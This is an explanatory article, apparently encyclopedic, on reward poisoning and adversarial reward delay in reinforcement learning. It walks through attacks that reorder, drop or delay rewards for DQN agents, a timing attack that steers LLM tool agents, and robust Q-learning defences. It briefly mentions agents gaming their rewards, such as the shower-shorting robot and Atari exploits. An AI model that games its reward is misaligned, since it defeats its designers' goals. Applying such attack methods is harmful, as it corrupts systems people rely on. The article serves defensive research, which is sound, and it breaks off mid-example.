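# Defences against falsified and delayed rewards in reinforcement learning

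## How rewards train an agent and how they can be falsified or delayed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. A reward is a single number that the agent receives after an action. Rewards are the agent's only indication of its goal, so anyone who can interfere with them can change what it learns. Reward poisoning means changing the value of rewards during training so that the agent learns a worse policy, or one that the attacker chose. An attacker who cannot change the numbers may still be able to delay them or get them recorded against the wrong action. Researchers have proposed defences against false rewards and built separate methods for handling rewards that arrive late for innocent reasons, such as a slow network. It is much less clear how well either approach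 works when an adversary chooses the delay.

### The Markov decision process and Q-learning

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a rule giving the reward. "Markov" means these rules depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state.

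Most agents aim to maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent collects the rewards 1, 0, 4, 0 and −2 over five steps. With γ = 0.9, their discounted sum at the first step is 1 + 0.81 × 4 − 0.6561 × 2, or about 2.93, compared with an undiscounted sum of 3.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. If that policy is the best possible one, the function is called Q*. An agent that knows Q* needs no further planning because it can pick the action with the highest value in each state.

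Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q* from experience. Each step yields a transition, a training record made up of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The agent then revises one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is the learning rate. In the third step of the example, the reward is 4. If the current estimate is 2, the best value in the next state is 3, and α = 0.1, the bracket comes to 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6.7 = 2.47. When the agent next updates the step that led here, this higher estimate can enter that update's maximum, so the effect of a reward, whether true or false, spreads through the table to earlier steps.

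With a finite table, the estimates converge to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. To keep trying every action, Q-learning agents usually pick one at random a small fraction of the time.

This backward flow already deals with one kind of delay. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) points out that a move in a video game may affect the score only thousands of steps later. The reward still arrives at the step where the score changes. A late signal is a different problem, because the environment has already produced the reward but the learner has not yet received it.

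### Deep Q-networks and the replay buffer

A table needs an entry for every pair of state and action, which is infeasible when the state is a screen image. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which reads the last four frames of a game and outputs one value per action. Training pushes each output towards the bracketed target above. On seven Atari games, the network beat earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three.

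The agent stores transitions in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in these experiments, and trains the network on random batches of 32 instead of on each transition as it comes. Successive frames closely resemble one another, and random sampling breaks up that correlation. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes replay as freeing the agent from processing transitions in the exact order in which they happened. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off.

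A replay buffer does not make an agent tolerant of disordered rewards. Replay shuffles whole transitions without changing their contents, so a reward stored with the wrong action stays with it. The buffer also multiplies the damage. The published algorithm draws one batch of 32 transitions for every transition it stores, so each one, correct or not, enters about 32 updates on average before newer ones overwrite it.

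In the Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training so that a single learning rate would suit all the games. This clipping would also limit the effect of an enormous false reward, but it would not correct a reversed sign.

### Episodes, bandits and regret

Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, and the environment resets after each one. The simplest task is the bandit, which is named after the slot machine and has no changing state. In each round, the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. Theorists often start with bandits because each action affects only its own reward.

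Regret is the reward lost over training compared with always following the best policy. If two arms give average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 and the agent pulls the worse one in 100 of 1,000 rounds, its expected regret is 100 × 0.2 = 20. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the agent keeps making mistakes at about the same rate. When rewards may be false, regret should be measured in true rewards, because an agent can score well on the falsified ones while choosing badly.

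### Where rewards come from and where an attacker can reach them

In the Atari experiments, a program computes the reward from the change in the game score. For a car learning to keep its lane, the reward may instead depend on the car's position relative to the lane markings, which software has to infer from cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) have this setting in mind in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

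Other rewards come from people. Recommendation systems use clicks, purchases or time spent on a page, and conversational systems can use the sentiment of a reply. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chatbot that compliments a user and interprets the user's feigned anger as a negative reward. Their real example is Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay shows that users will corrupt a learning system on purpose, but it is weaker evidence about reward poisoning, because the users visibly supplied conversation rather than numerical rewards.

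When reinforcement learning is applied to a language model, the next token (a word or part of one) is the action, the text so far is the state, and the model's probabilities for the next token are the policy (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward often comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies how an attacker can falsify these choices before any reward exists. The paper distinguishes reward poisoning from action poisoning, which alters the agent's action before it takes effect, and from environment poisoning, which can alter how one state leads to another. Repairing the rewards does not undo action or environment poisoning.

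An attacker can interfere with rewards at several points between the source and the learner. Zhang and colleagues place their attacker between the environment and the agent, where it sees each reward and adds or subtracts an amount up to a fixed cap. If the agent learns from a recorded data set, the attacker can edit the stored file instead, which Zhang and colleagues consider easier because all the data are available at once.

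Sarkar and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over the scheduler, the component that decides when each computation runs. Their example is ROS 2, a software framework for robots, whose modular design lets an attacker replace the scheduler. The attacker may be able to read the learner's memory through side channels, which are indirect traces such as cache activity. Writing to that memory is often much harder because the operating system isolates processes. The attacker therefore cannot change a reward's value but can still decide when it arrives.

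### Four kinds of interference

The table shows the five rewards above under four kinds of interference. The last column gives the Q-learning estimate for the third step after one update, with the same starting figures.

| What the learner has on record | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Estimate for step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2.47 |
| Changed value | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 1.67 |
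| Dropped reward | 1 | 0 | none | 0 | −2 | 2.00 (no update) |
| Late reward, before arrival | 1 | 0 | pending | 0 | −2 | 2.00 (no update yet) |
| Late reward, after arrival | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2.47 |
| Misassigned rewards | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 1.87 |

**A changed value** is the classic form of reward poisoning. Here the attacker has reversed the sign of the third reward, so an estimate falls when it should have risen. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that controls a wireless network. Whenever the agent is doing well, the attacker flips the sign of its reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1, so the agent learns to treat its best actions as harmful.

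**A dropped reward** never arrives, and its effect depends on how the learner handles the gap. If the learner discards the transition, it loses one piece of data, which is harmless when drops are random. But an attacker who drops only the good rewards of one action lowers that action's average, even though the remaining rewards are genuine. If the learner records a zero instead, the drop changes the reward's value, and the estimate in the example moves to 2.07. The effect is worst when the learner pairs rewards with steps in order of arrival. If the third reward is dropped, the learner assigns the fourth reward to the third step and the fifth to the fourth, and every later record is wrong too.

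**A late reward** arrives after its step, but the agent still knows which step it belongs to. In the example, the 4 arrives at step 5, labelled "step 3". The record is complete and correct from then on. The harm is that the agent chose its actions with an out-of-date estimate until the reward arrived. The delay limit δ is the largest number of steps by which the attacker can hold back one reward, and the total delay Λ is the sum of the delays of all feedback over training. The single late reward here adds 2 to Λ.

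**A misassigned reward** is a true reward recorded in the transition of a different step. Suppose the attacker holds back the rewards of the last three steps, then releases them without labels and with the 4 and the −2 exchanged. All five rewards are genuine, and their sum is still 3. The largest and smallest values are also unchanged, so a check on the list of values would not detect the exchange. But the action at step 3, which earned 4, is now recorded with −2, and the action at step 5, which earned −2, is recorded with 4. For each of these transitions, the effect is the same as changing the reward's value, by −6 at step 3 and by +6 at step 5.

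A reward held back for two steps can be either late or misassigned, depending on whether the learner still knows which step it belongs to. If the reward has a label the learner can trust, the learner only has to wait for it. Without such a label, the learner has false data, which waiting cannot correct. A paper with "delay" in its title may be about either problem. Sarkar and colleagues call their attack on learners of two Atari games a reward delay attack, but it gives the transition of one step the reward of another, which makes it misassignment.

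### Who interferes, when, and with what knowledge

Tampering by an outsider differs from an agent's own exploitation of a badly specified reward. If the designer of a chess program rewards it for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Mnih and colleagues mention a milder real case, in which an earlier evolutionary method, trained repeatedly on identical runs of a game, found strategies that exploited design flaws in several Atari games, although nobody had altered the reward signal. Defences against tampering assume that a correct reward exists behind the observed one and try to recover it or limit the harm. If the specification itself is wrong, the agent will have the wrong goal even if a defence recovers the specified reward perfectly.

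Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish poisoning during training from attacks during inference, when the model is in use. An inference attack typically alters what the agent perceives, for instance a few pixels of a frame, to provoke a bad action. It leaves the policy unchanged and does harm only while it continues, whereas poisoning produces a bad policy that remains after training.

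Some newer agents continue to learn after training, using a record of recent interactions without any change to their parameters. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers such agents when an attacker falsifies a fraction of their rewards (a model called Huber contamination) at test time. Poisoning still works on these agents after training because they learn during use.

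Theorems also depend on how much the attacker can react. An oblivious adversary fixes its choices before learning starts, while an adaptive one reacts to what the learner does. Randomising its actions helps a learner against an oblivious adversary, which can't know in advance which actions the learner will take.

Papers define non-adaptive and adaptive attacks differently. For Zhang and colleagues, a non-adaptive attack may depend on the current state, action and next state, and an adaptive one may also use the agent's table of Q-values. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a non-adaptive attacker sees the latest state, action and reward, and an adaptive one also uses earlier interactions. The non-adaptive attackers in both papers respond to what the agent has just done, so they are stronger than a strictly oblivious adversary.

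Adaptive attacks can be much faster than non-adaptive ones. Zhang and colleagues use a chain of five states in which every move gives a reward of −0.1 and the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The best policy is to walk right, but the attacker wants an agent in the leftmost state to keep walking into the wall. For their non-adaptive attack, the bound on the time needed grows exponentially with the number of states, because the attack has to wait for the agent to try every action in every state by chance. Their adaptive attack steers the agent towards the target states one at a time, and the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially. However, it requires larger changes to the rewards, and the attacker must be targeting only a few states.

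### What a defence can promise

The strongest statements about learning under attack are mathematical and take several forms. A bound on regret limits how much true reward the agent loses over all of training, including through early mistakes. A bound on value error limits how far the estimated values can be from the true ones. Zhang and colleagues prove a value-error bound for ordinary Q-learning with a table. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, every estimate eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of Q*. This bound is the discounted sum of a constant error of Δ at every step: Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.5.

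A certificate guarantees that some outcome cannot happen as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit. Zhang and colleagues derive one from their error bound. At worst, the attack lowers the best action's value by Δ/(1 − γ) and raises a rival's by the same amount, so the best action still ranks first if its lead is more than twice this amount. The agent therefore learns the optimal policy whenever Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest lead in any state. If the smallest lead is 2, the threshold is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

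This certificate also holds against adaptive attackers, which is a strength. But it covers only what happens eventually, and an agent could lose a great deal of reward before then, which a regret bound would measure.

For deep networks, researchers often have only a measured score, which they get by training an agent under attack and recording how it performs. Sarkar and colleagues, for instance, report the total reward in test games and, for attackers with a particular aim, how often the trained agent takes the attacker's chosen action in the states the attacker targets. These scores apply to realistic agents that no theorem covers, but they hold only for the attacks tested, and a cleverer attack may do more damage.

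A defence may also score well mainly because the task is hard to attack. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which an attacker with a limited budget can force a chosen policy. In some of these problems, the attacker cannot succeed without a large budget, even when the agent runs a standard algorithm with no defence. An experiment on a defence therefore needs an undefended agent for comparison and a task where the attack is known to work.

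## Experiments with delayed rewards in two Atari games

Sarkar and colleagues presented reward delay attacks on deep Q-networks in October 2022 at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security. They also tested one simple defence, which checks the order in which rewards arrive. The attacks severely degraded the performance of undefended agents, and the defence gave little protection.

### How the attacker reorders rewards

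From the compromised scheduler, the attacker can hold back any reward for up to δ steps in a small store. At each training step:

1. The agent acts, and the environment produces a true reward.
2. The attacker puts this reward in its store.
3. The attacker picks one reward from the store and passes it to the learner, which records it in the transition of the current step.
4. The attacker discards any reward that it has held for longer than δ steps.

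The five rewards in the previous section's example were 1, 0, 4, 0 and −2. At step 3, the attacker might hold the first three and release the 1. The learner then records 1 for an action that earned 4. The 4 stays in the store until the attacker attaches it to a later step or discards it. The attack therefore misassigns some rewards and drops others, and the experiments do not show how much of the harm comes from each.

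To choose which reward to release, the attacker trains its own deep Q-network while the learner trains. The network's inputs are the learner's current Q-function, the learner's latest transition and the contents of the store. The attacker can't measure its real success until the learner has finished training, so Sarkar and colleagues give it a substitute goal that it can calculate at every step. An untargeted attacker, which only tries to make the agent score badly, calculates how the released reward would change the learner's estimates. Its own reward is higher the further this change moves the learner away from actions the learner had rated highly. A targeted attacker tries to make the agent take a particular action in certain states, and its own reward is positive when an update brings the learner closer to doing so.

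The experiments compare the learned attack with two cruder baselines. In the random attack, the attacker releases a reward picked at random from the store. In the fixed-delay attack, every reward arrives δ steps late. Neither baseline needs to read the learner's memory or train a second network. If these baselines work, a defender gains little by hiding the learner's Q-function.

### Scores in Pong and Breakout

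The learner is a double deep Q-network with a duelling architecture. Double Q-learning separates choosing the best next action from estimating its value, which reduces overestimates. The duelling architecture estimates how good a state is separately from how much each action adds. The attacker's network has the same design. The delay limit δ is 8 steps unless stated otherwise, and the attacker controls the reward at every step of training.

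Sarkar and colleagues ran their test games after each training episode. They report the results mainly as curves and give only a few approximate values in the text, so small differences between attacks deserve little weight. They do not say in the text how many training runs each curve is based on.

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the agent's score is its points minus its opponent's. Under the untargeted attack, the agent finished near −21, so it lost almost every point. In Breakout, where the player scores by breaking bricks, it finished near zero. Agents trained without interference learned both games well.

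The random and fixed-delay attacks did about as much damage as the learned one. This is the most troubling result for a defender, because it suggests that an attacker can stop an agent from learning without knowing anything about it. The result is weaker evidence about the merits of the learned attack, because −21 is the lowest possible score in Pong. Once a random attack has pushed the agent there, a cleverer attack cannot lower the score further.

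The same floor affects the test of longer delays. When Sarkar and colleagues doubled δ from 8 to 16, the untargeted attack improved only very slightly. They conclude that even a fairly short delay can make DQN learning entirely ineffective. That is a fair reading of the result at 8 steps, but the comparison is little help in judging how harm grows with delay, because there was hardly any reward left to lose. Testing delays of one or two steps, or an attacker who interferes with only a fraction of the rewards, would have been more informative.

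Sarkar and colleagues continued to train networks that already played well, but with tampered rewards. The scores fell quickly in both games, and the crude attacks again worked about as well as the learned one. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would therefore need protection for as long as it learns.

The targeted attack is harder because the attacker must cause a specific failure, in this case making the agent stay still in states where a well-trained network would have moved. The learned attack achieved this clearly more often than the baselines, and its success rate rose over training. The baselines' success rates either stayed roughly constant, at a level Sarkar and colleagues attribute to chance, or fell slightly. Raising δ did not change the learned attack's success rate.

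A hand-written rule also worked well. In a target state, the attacker releases the highest stored reward if the learner currently prefers the action the attacker wants, and the lowest if it does not. In all other states, the attacker releases a reward at random. The attacker still has to know which action the learner prefers, so hiding the Q-function might hinder this attack, though it would not stop the random attack.

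These results show that an attacker can steer an agent by changing only the timing of rewards, but "do not move" is an easy target action. Sarkar and colleagues did not try to make the agent move left in some states and right in others, which would have required finer control. Their text gives no overall success rate for the attack. The survey by Wu and colleagues reports that the attack induced the target action in 75% of target states, but that figure does not appear in the original text, so it is best not to rely on it.

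### A check on the order of rewards

Sarkar and colleagues then consider a learner with a minimal defence. Its sensor data carry time stamps that the attacker can't forge, so the learner can tell if it receives an older reward after a newer one. An attacker who wants to stay undetected must therefore release rewards in their original order, but can still delay or drop them. They call this a reward shifting attack.

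In the experiments, the attacker waits until its store holds eight rewards, discards some of the oldest and releases the rest in sequence. A trained network selects the cut-off for discarding, which can be no later than the fourth position. The baseline selects the cut-off at random.

The following table applies such a check to the five-step example. The number in brackets is the reward's time stamp, the step at which the environment produced it.

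| What the learner records | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | In order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 (1) | 0 (2) | 4 (3) | 0 (4) | −2 (5) | Yes |
| Third and fifth exchanged | 1 (1) | 0 (2) | −2 (5) | 0 (4) | 4 (3) | No |
| First reward dropped | 0 (2) | 4 (3) | 0 (4) | −2 (5) | none yet | Yes |
| Every reward one step late | none | 1 (1) | 0 (2) | 4 (3) | 0 (4) | Yes |

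The check detects the exchange because stamp 4 follows stamp 5. It misses the last two cases, although every recorded reward in them belongs to a different step. In both, the learner records 0 for the action at step 3, which earned 4. The learner raises its estimate for that step to 2.07 instead of 2.47 and credits the 4 to a neighbouring action.

The defence fails because the learner compares each stamp only with the previous one, not with the time of the transition in which it is about to store the reward. Using the stamp to return the reward to its own transition would be a different defence. A stricter rule that required consecutive stamps would reveal the dropped reward in the third row of the table. It would still accept the fourth row, where every reward is late but none is missing.

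This weakness was already visible in the fixed-delay baseline from the first set of experiments. The baseline delayed every reward by eight steps, which keeps the rewards in order, so an order check would not detect the delay. Yet the agents trained under it scored about as badly as the others.

The results with reward shifting were nearly as bad. In Pong, the learned attack reduced the agent's score to about −20, which means it won roughly one point per game rather than none. In Breakout, the score stayed far below that of an unattacked agent. As before, networks that could already play lost their skill quickly, even when the attacker chose its cut-offs at random. Targeted shifting had a higher success rate than random shifting in both games, and the gap grew over training.

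The check may have weakened crude attacks a little, though far from enough to protect the learner. Sarkar and colleagues describe both the learned and the random shifting attacks as being as effective as the unrestricted ones, but also report that the learned version was now noticeably better than the random version. These statements are only loosely consistent. If the gap is real, an attacker without access to the learner does slightly less damage when it has to preserve the order.

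Sarkar and colleagues represent the defence as a restriction on what the attacker may do, and assume that the attacker obeys it to avoid discovery. No learner in the experiments raises an alarm, rejects a suspicious reward or recovers from one, so the experiments can't show how often an ordinary network fault would trigger a false alarm, or what the learner should do after a real one. They do show that even a perfect order check would leave the agent exposed.

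### Why eight steps did so much damage

Other experiments make the effect of the fixed delay look surprisingly large. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, delayed rewards by a constant number of steps to imitate the slow feedback of real systems, not an attack. They trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. Performance did not drop significantly until the delay reached about 100 steps, except on the humanoid task, where it dropped at much shorter delays.

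So an eight-step delay does not always ruin reinforcement learning. The two sets of experiments differ in both task and algorithm, and no experiment has separated their effects. One plausible explanation is how the rewards change over time. When a simulated body walks, its reward usually changes gradually, so a reward from eight steps ago is often close to the present one. In Pong, the reward is zero except when someone wins a point, so an eight-step delay can attach the reward for that point to the start of the next rally.

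The learner's short memory may also contribute. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) point out in *MDP Playground*, a set of small test environments for learning algorithms, that an agent facing a delay of d steps needs to see at least the last d observations and actions to choose optimally. Otherwise it partly credits actions that had nothing to do with the reward. They also added delays to the Atari game Q*bert, which made the game harder for a DQN. A standard DQN sees only the last four frames, so after a delay of eight steps it no longer sees the situation that produced the reward.

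A longer memory could help with a constant delay, because the learner could discover that each reward belongs to the action eight steps back. It would help much less against the random attack, because the delay varies and nothing would indicate which remembered action earned the reward. Sarkar and colleagues' results can't confirm this difference, since both attacks reduced the scores to the minimum.

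### How far the results reach

The experiments cover only two games and one family of algorithms, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. Sarkar and colleagues expect their attacks to carry over easily to other variants of deep Q-learning, which is plausible because these variants all learn from stored transitions in a similar way. It is less clear whether the attacks would work against policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Many of these methods learn from whole stretches of experience instead of single transitions. If a method credits an action with the sum of all later rewards, moving a reward by a few steps within an episode leaves many of those sums unchanged. Dropping a reward, or moving it to before the action that earned it, would still do harm.

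The available evidence on policy-gradient methods comes from experiments with delayed rewards but no adversary who watched the learner and chose when to release each reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two algorithms, one of which, D4PG, uses a form of policy gradient. Rajan and colleagues included another policy-gradient method, A3C, in their tests on small artificial tasks and found that reward delay harmed the agents.

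The attacker in the Atari experiments is also very strong. It controls every reward throughout training, and in its learned form it reads the learner's entire Q-function. All the results depend on its control of the rewards, but only the targeted attack needs the Q-function, since random delays were enough to destroy performance. An attacker who could hold back only one reward in a hundred might achieve much less, though the experiments don't show how much less. But the attacker's network starts training at the same time as the learner's, so its early choices are poor. An attacker who had practised on a copy of the system might steer the agent more effectively.

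As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments, a direct follow-up or a test of the same attacks on policy-gradient methods. Wu and colleagues' October 2025 survey lists DQN as the work's only algorithm and Pong and Breakout as its only environments. Research on delay has continued, but often on signals other than rewards. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), which concerns several agents learning together, defines delays in observations, actions and rewards but studies only the first two.

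In the closest recent work, *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) studies an attack on agents built on large language models, which consult external tools and read the responses as they arrive. The attacker can delay a response by a limited time but can't change, drop or speed up any response. In one test, an agent used three responses, about reliability, risk and cost, to choose between three providers of cloud backup. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the attacker's preferred provider in 30 runs when the responses arrived in their natural order. When a delay of 136 milliseconds moved the reliability response from first to last, the model chose that provider in 83.3% of runs. The same delay had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash and made Gemini 3.6 Flash much less likely to choose the attacker's preferred provider.

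Vashagh also tested a defence that waits for all three responses and then presents them in a standard order. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the attacker's provider in 15 runs with this defence. Unlike the order check in the Atari experiments, the defence restores each piece of information to its proper place. But the problem is easier here, because the agent knows which tool produced each response and every response eventually arrives. Sarkar and colleagues' attacker can discard rewards, so a learner that waited for a complete set could wait forever.

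## Proofs for value estimates when a fraction of rewards is false

The attacker in the Atari experiments controlled every reward. Statistical defences assume instead that most rewards are true but that the learner doesn't know which. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) proved how close a modified form of Q-learning can come to the correct values under this assumption, and they extended the result to more realistic data in 2026. Their proofs require a limit on the share of false rewards, just as every defence requires some limit on what the attacker can do.

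### Why a defence needs an assumption

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes false rewards with a corruption function, which converts each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

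No agent can learn reliably if every corruption function is possible. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pairs each possible world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The corruption functions of the two worlds differ so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and its two true rewards at each step add up to 1.

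Over 100 steps, an agent that earns 80 in the first world earns only 20 in the second. If the best policy in each world earns 100 and the worst earns 0, the agent's regret is 20 in the first world and 80 in the second, and no agent can bring the larger regret below 50. In general, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is false and the reward for showering is genuine.

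Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers can guarantee true rewards in some states, and that only a limited number of the other states give false ones. They also consider a cap on the size of each falsification, which Zhang and colleagues' certificate relies on, but reject it because all their examples violate it. The robot may observe a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0, which is the largest possible error.

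In this model, the false reward is fixed for each state. A thousand visits to the shower produce a thousand false rewards, so more data does not help. Maity and Mitra instead assume that only a small fraction of the rewards recorded for each state and action are false. Repeated visits then produce mostly genuine rewards, and the learner can look for the typical value in the record.

### Huber contamination and the trimmed mean

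Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is a simple model of this kind. At each step, the learner observes the true reward with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, it observes a value of any size chosen by the attacker. The corruption fraction ε must be below one half. The attacker can base its choice on everything that has happened so far, but it cannot influence which rewards it gets to replace.

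Suppose a learner has tried one action ten times in the same state and recorded nine rewards of 1 and one false reward of 1,000. The ordinary average is 100.9. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest values gives 1. If the attacker raises the false reward to a million, the ordinary average rises to 100,000.9, but the trimmed mean is still 1.

Real rewards vary, so the learner can't always tell a false reward from a rare genuine one. All three of Maity and Mitra's algorithms use versions of a trimmed mean that Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson published in 2021. It works as follows:

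1. Split the recorded rewards for one state and action into two halves.
2. Sort the first half and read off a low and a high cut-off. The larger ε is, the further these cut-offs move in from the extremes.
3. In the second half, replace every value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself.
4. Average the second half.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the true rewards, M the number of recorded rewards and p the accepted probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − p, the error of the estimate is at most

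c σ ( √ε + √(log(8/p) / M) ),

where c is a fixed constant. The second term shrinks as the learner collects more data, but the first does not. The size of the false rewards does not appear at all. The true rewards need only a finite variance, so they may include occasional very large values.

Lugosi and Mendelson's guarantee needs at least about 290 rewards, even when none are false (ε = 0) and a 1% chance of failure is allowed. With fewer, their formula does not place the low cut-off below the high one.

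### How biased rewards distort values

A constant bias of b in every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every value, as in Zhang and colleagues' value-error bound. At γ = 0.99, this is 100b, so the bias of 99.9 in the ten-reward example would raise every value by 9,990.

An equal bias on every reward leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so an attacker does more harm by biasing the rewards for different actions in different directions. Maity and Mitra prove that under Huber contamination, ordinary Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if the average observed rewards were the true rewards, and they construct a five-state task in which this is disastrous.

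In one state of this task, going left gives a reward of d and going right gives −d. The two actions are otherwise equivalent. Take d = 1 and let a fraction ε = 0.01 of the rewards be false, with the attacker reporting −299 for left and 299 for right. The average observed reward is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2 for left and 2 for right. Ordinary Q-learning therefore learns to go right, although 99% of the rewards it received were true. With larger false rewards, the attacker can make the error in the values as large as it likes, however small ε is.

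### Robust synchronous Q-learning

Maity and Mitra's first algorithm is for a synchronous setting, where at every iteration the learner receives a reward and a next state for every state-action pair, as it could from a simulator. The attacker knows the whole task and chooses which iterations to falsify, but at any point in training it may have falsified at most a fraction ε of the iterations so far. This makes it stronger than the attacker in Huber's model, who can falsify only when a random coin flip allows it.

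For each pair, the learner repeats these steps at every iteration:

1. It adds the observed reward to the pair's history.
2. It computes the trimmed mean of the whole history.
3. If the result is larger in size than a threshold, it pulls the result back to the threshold.
4. It makes an ordinary Q-learning update, with this estimate in place of the latest reward.

The trimmed mean can occasionally fail, and early in training there is too little data for its guarantee to apply. Without the threshold, a single enormous estimate would enter the table and spread to other states. The threshold starts at twice the known bound on rewards. Once there is enough data, it becomes the bound plus a margin that shrinks as the history grows.

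Let r̄ be the bound on rewards and T the number of iterations. Maity and Mitra prove that, with high probability, the largest error in the table is at most the sum of three parts. The first is the initial error divided by T, which soon becomes negligible. The others, without constants and logarithms, are:

- a statistical term, r̄ / ((1 − γ)^2.5 √T)
- a corruption term, r̄ √ε / (1 − γ)

The statistical term depends on T and γ in the same way as earlier bounds for Q-learning without an attacker, and four times as much data halves it. The corruption term remains however long training lasts. The paper's abstract gives this term as order ε, but the theorem proves order √ε, which is a much weaker guarantee when ε is small (at ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1).

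The theorem requires ε to be below 1/16, and the paper contains no simulations. The synchronous setting is also unrealistic for an agent that learns by acting, because it visits only one state-action pair at a time.

### Robust Async-Q

Maity and Mitra (2026) removed this restriction in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their algorithm, Robust Async-Q, keeps a separate reward history for each state-action pair and updates only the pair it has just visited. The attacker now follows Huber's model.

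The rejection rule is stricter than before. During a burn-in period, the threshold is zero, so the learner treats every reward as zero and its table does not change. Afterwards, the learner replaces any estimate beyond the threshold with zero instead of reducing it to the threshold. The threshold then shrinks because the histories grow and the estimates should become more accurate.

Both the burn-in and the threshold depend on λ, the share of steps in which the learner visits its rarest state-action pair. One of Maity and Mitra's simulated tasks has 25 states and 10 actions, so 250 pairs, with average rewards between 0 and 10 and a variance of at most 10. If the learner visits all pairs equally often, λ is 1/250. With a million training steps and a 5% chance of failure, the burn-in formula gives about 343,000 steps, or about a third of training. With ε = 0.01 and the constant of about 100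 that Maity and Mitra use, the threshold then falls from about 86 towards 42.

Since no true average exceeds 10, the threshold can catch only very large errors, and the trimmed mean provides most of the protection against false rewards. Maity and Mitra prove that, with high probability, the learner never rejects an estimate after the burn-in.

The error bound has the same form as before, but rare visits multiply the statistical term by 1/λ^1.5 and the corruption term by 1/λ. In this task, 1/λ is 250.

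Maity and Mitra also cover two harder cases. In the first, the scale of the rewards is unknown, so the learner can replace the missing limit with a growing function of time, such as t⁵. This exceeds 1,000 by the fourth step and soon passes any realistic limit. The corruption term stays the same. In the second, the data come from one continuous run, in which each state depends on the last. The learner uses only every τ-th step, with τ large enough that the steps it keeps are nearly independent, and the statistical term grows by a factor of √τ.

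These bounds describe how the error scales, but they do not give a tolerance that a designer could rely on. In the 250-pair task with ε = 0.01, the proven upper limit on the error in a single reward estimate is at least 100 × √10 × 0.1, or about 32. The true averages all lie between 0 and 10, so always guessing 5, without any data, would give an error of at most 5. The constant of 100 is large enough for the proof to work, and the real error may be far smaller.

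### An error that no algorithm can remove

Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound. For any method of estimating the values, there is a task and an attack for which the error is at least a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ) with probability at least one quarter. This is true even if the learner observes a reward for every pair at every step.

The proof constructs two tasks with different values but identical observed rewards. A simple pair of this kind has a single action:

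- In task A, the true reward is always 0. The attacker reports 10 whenever the coin lands tails, which happens in 1% of steps.
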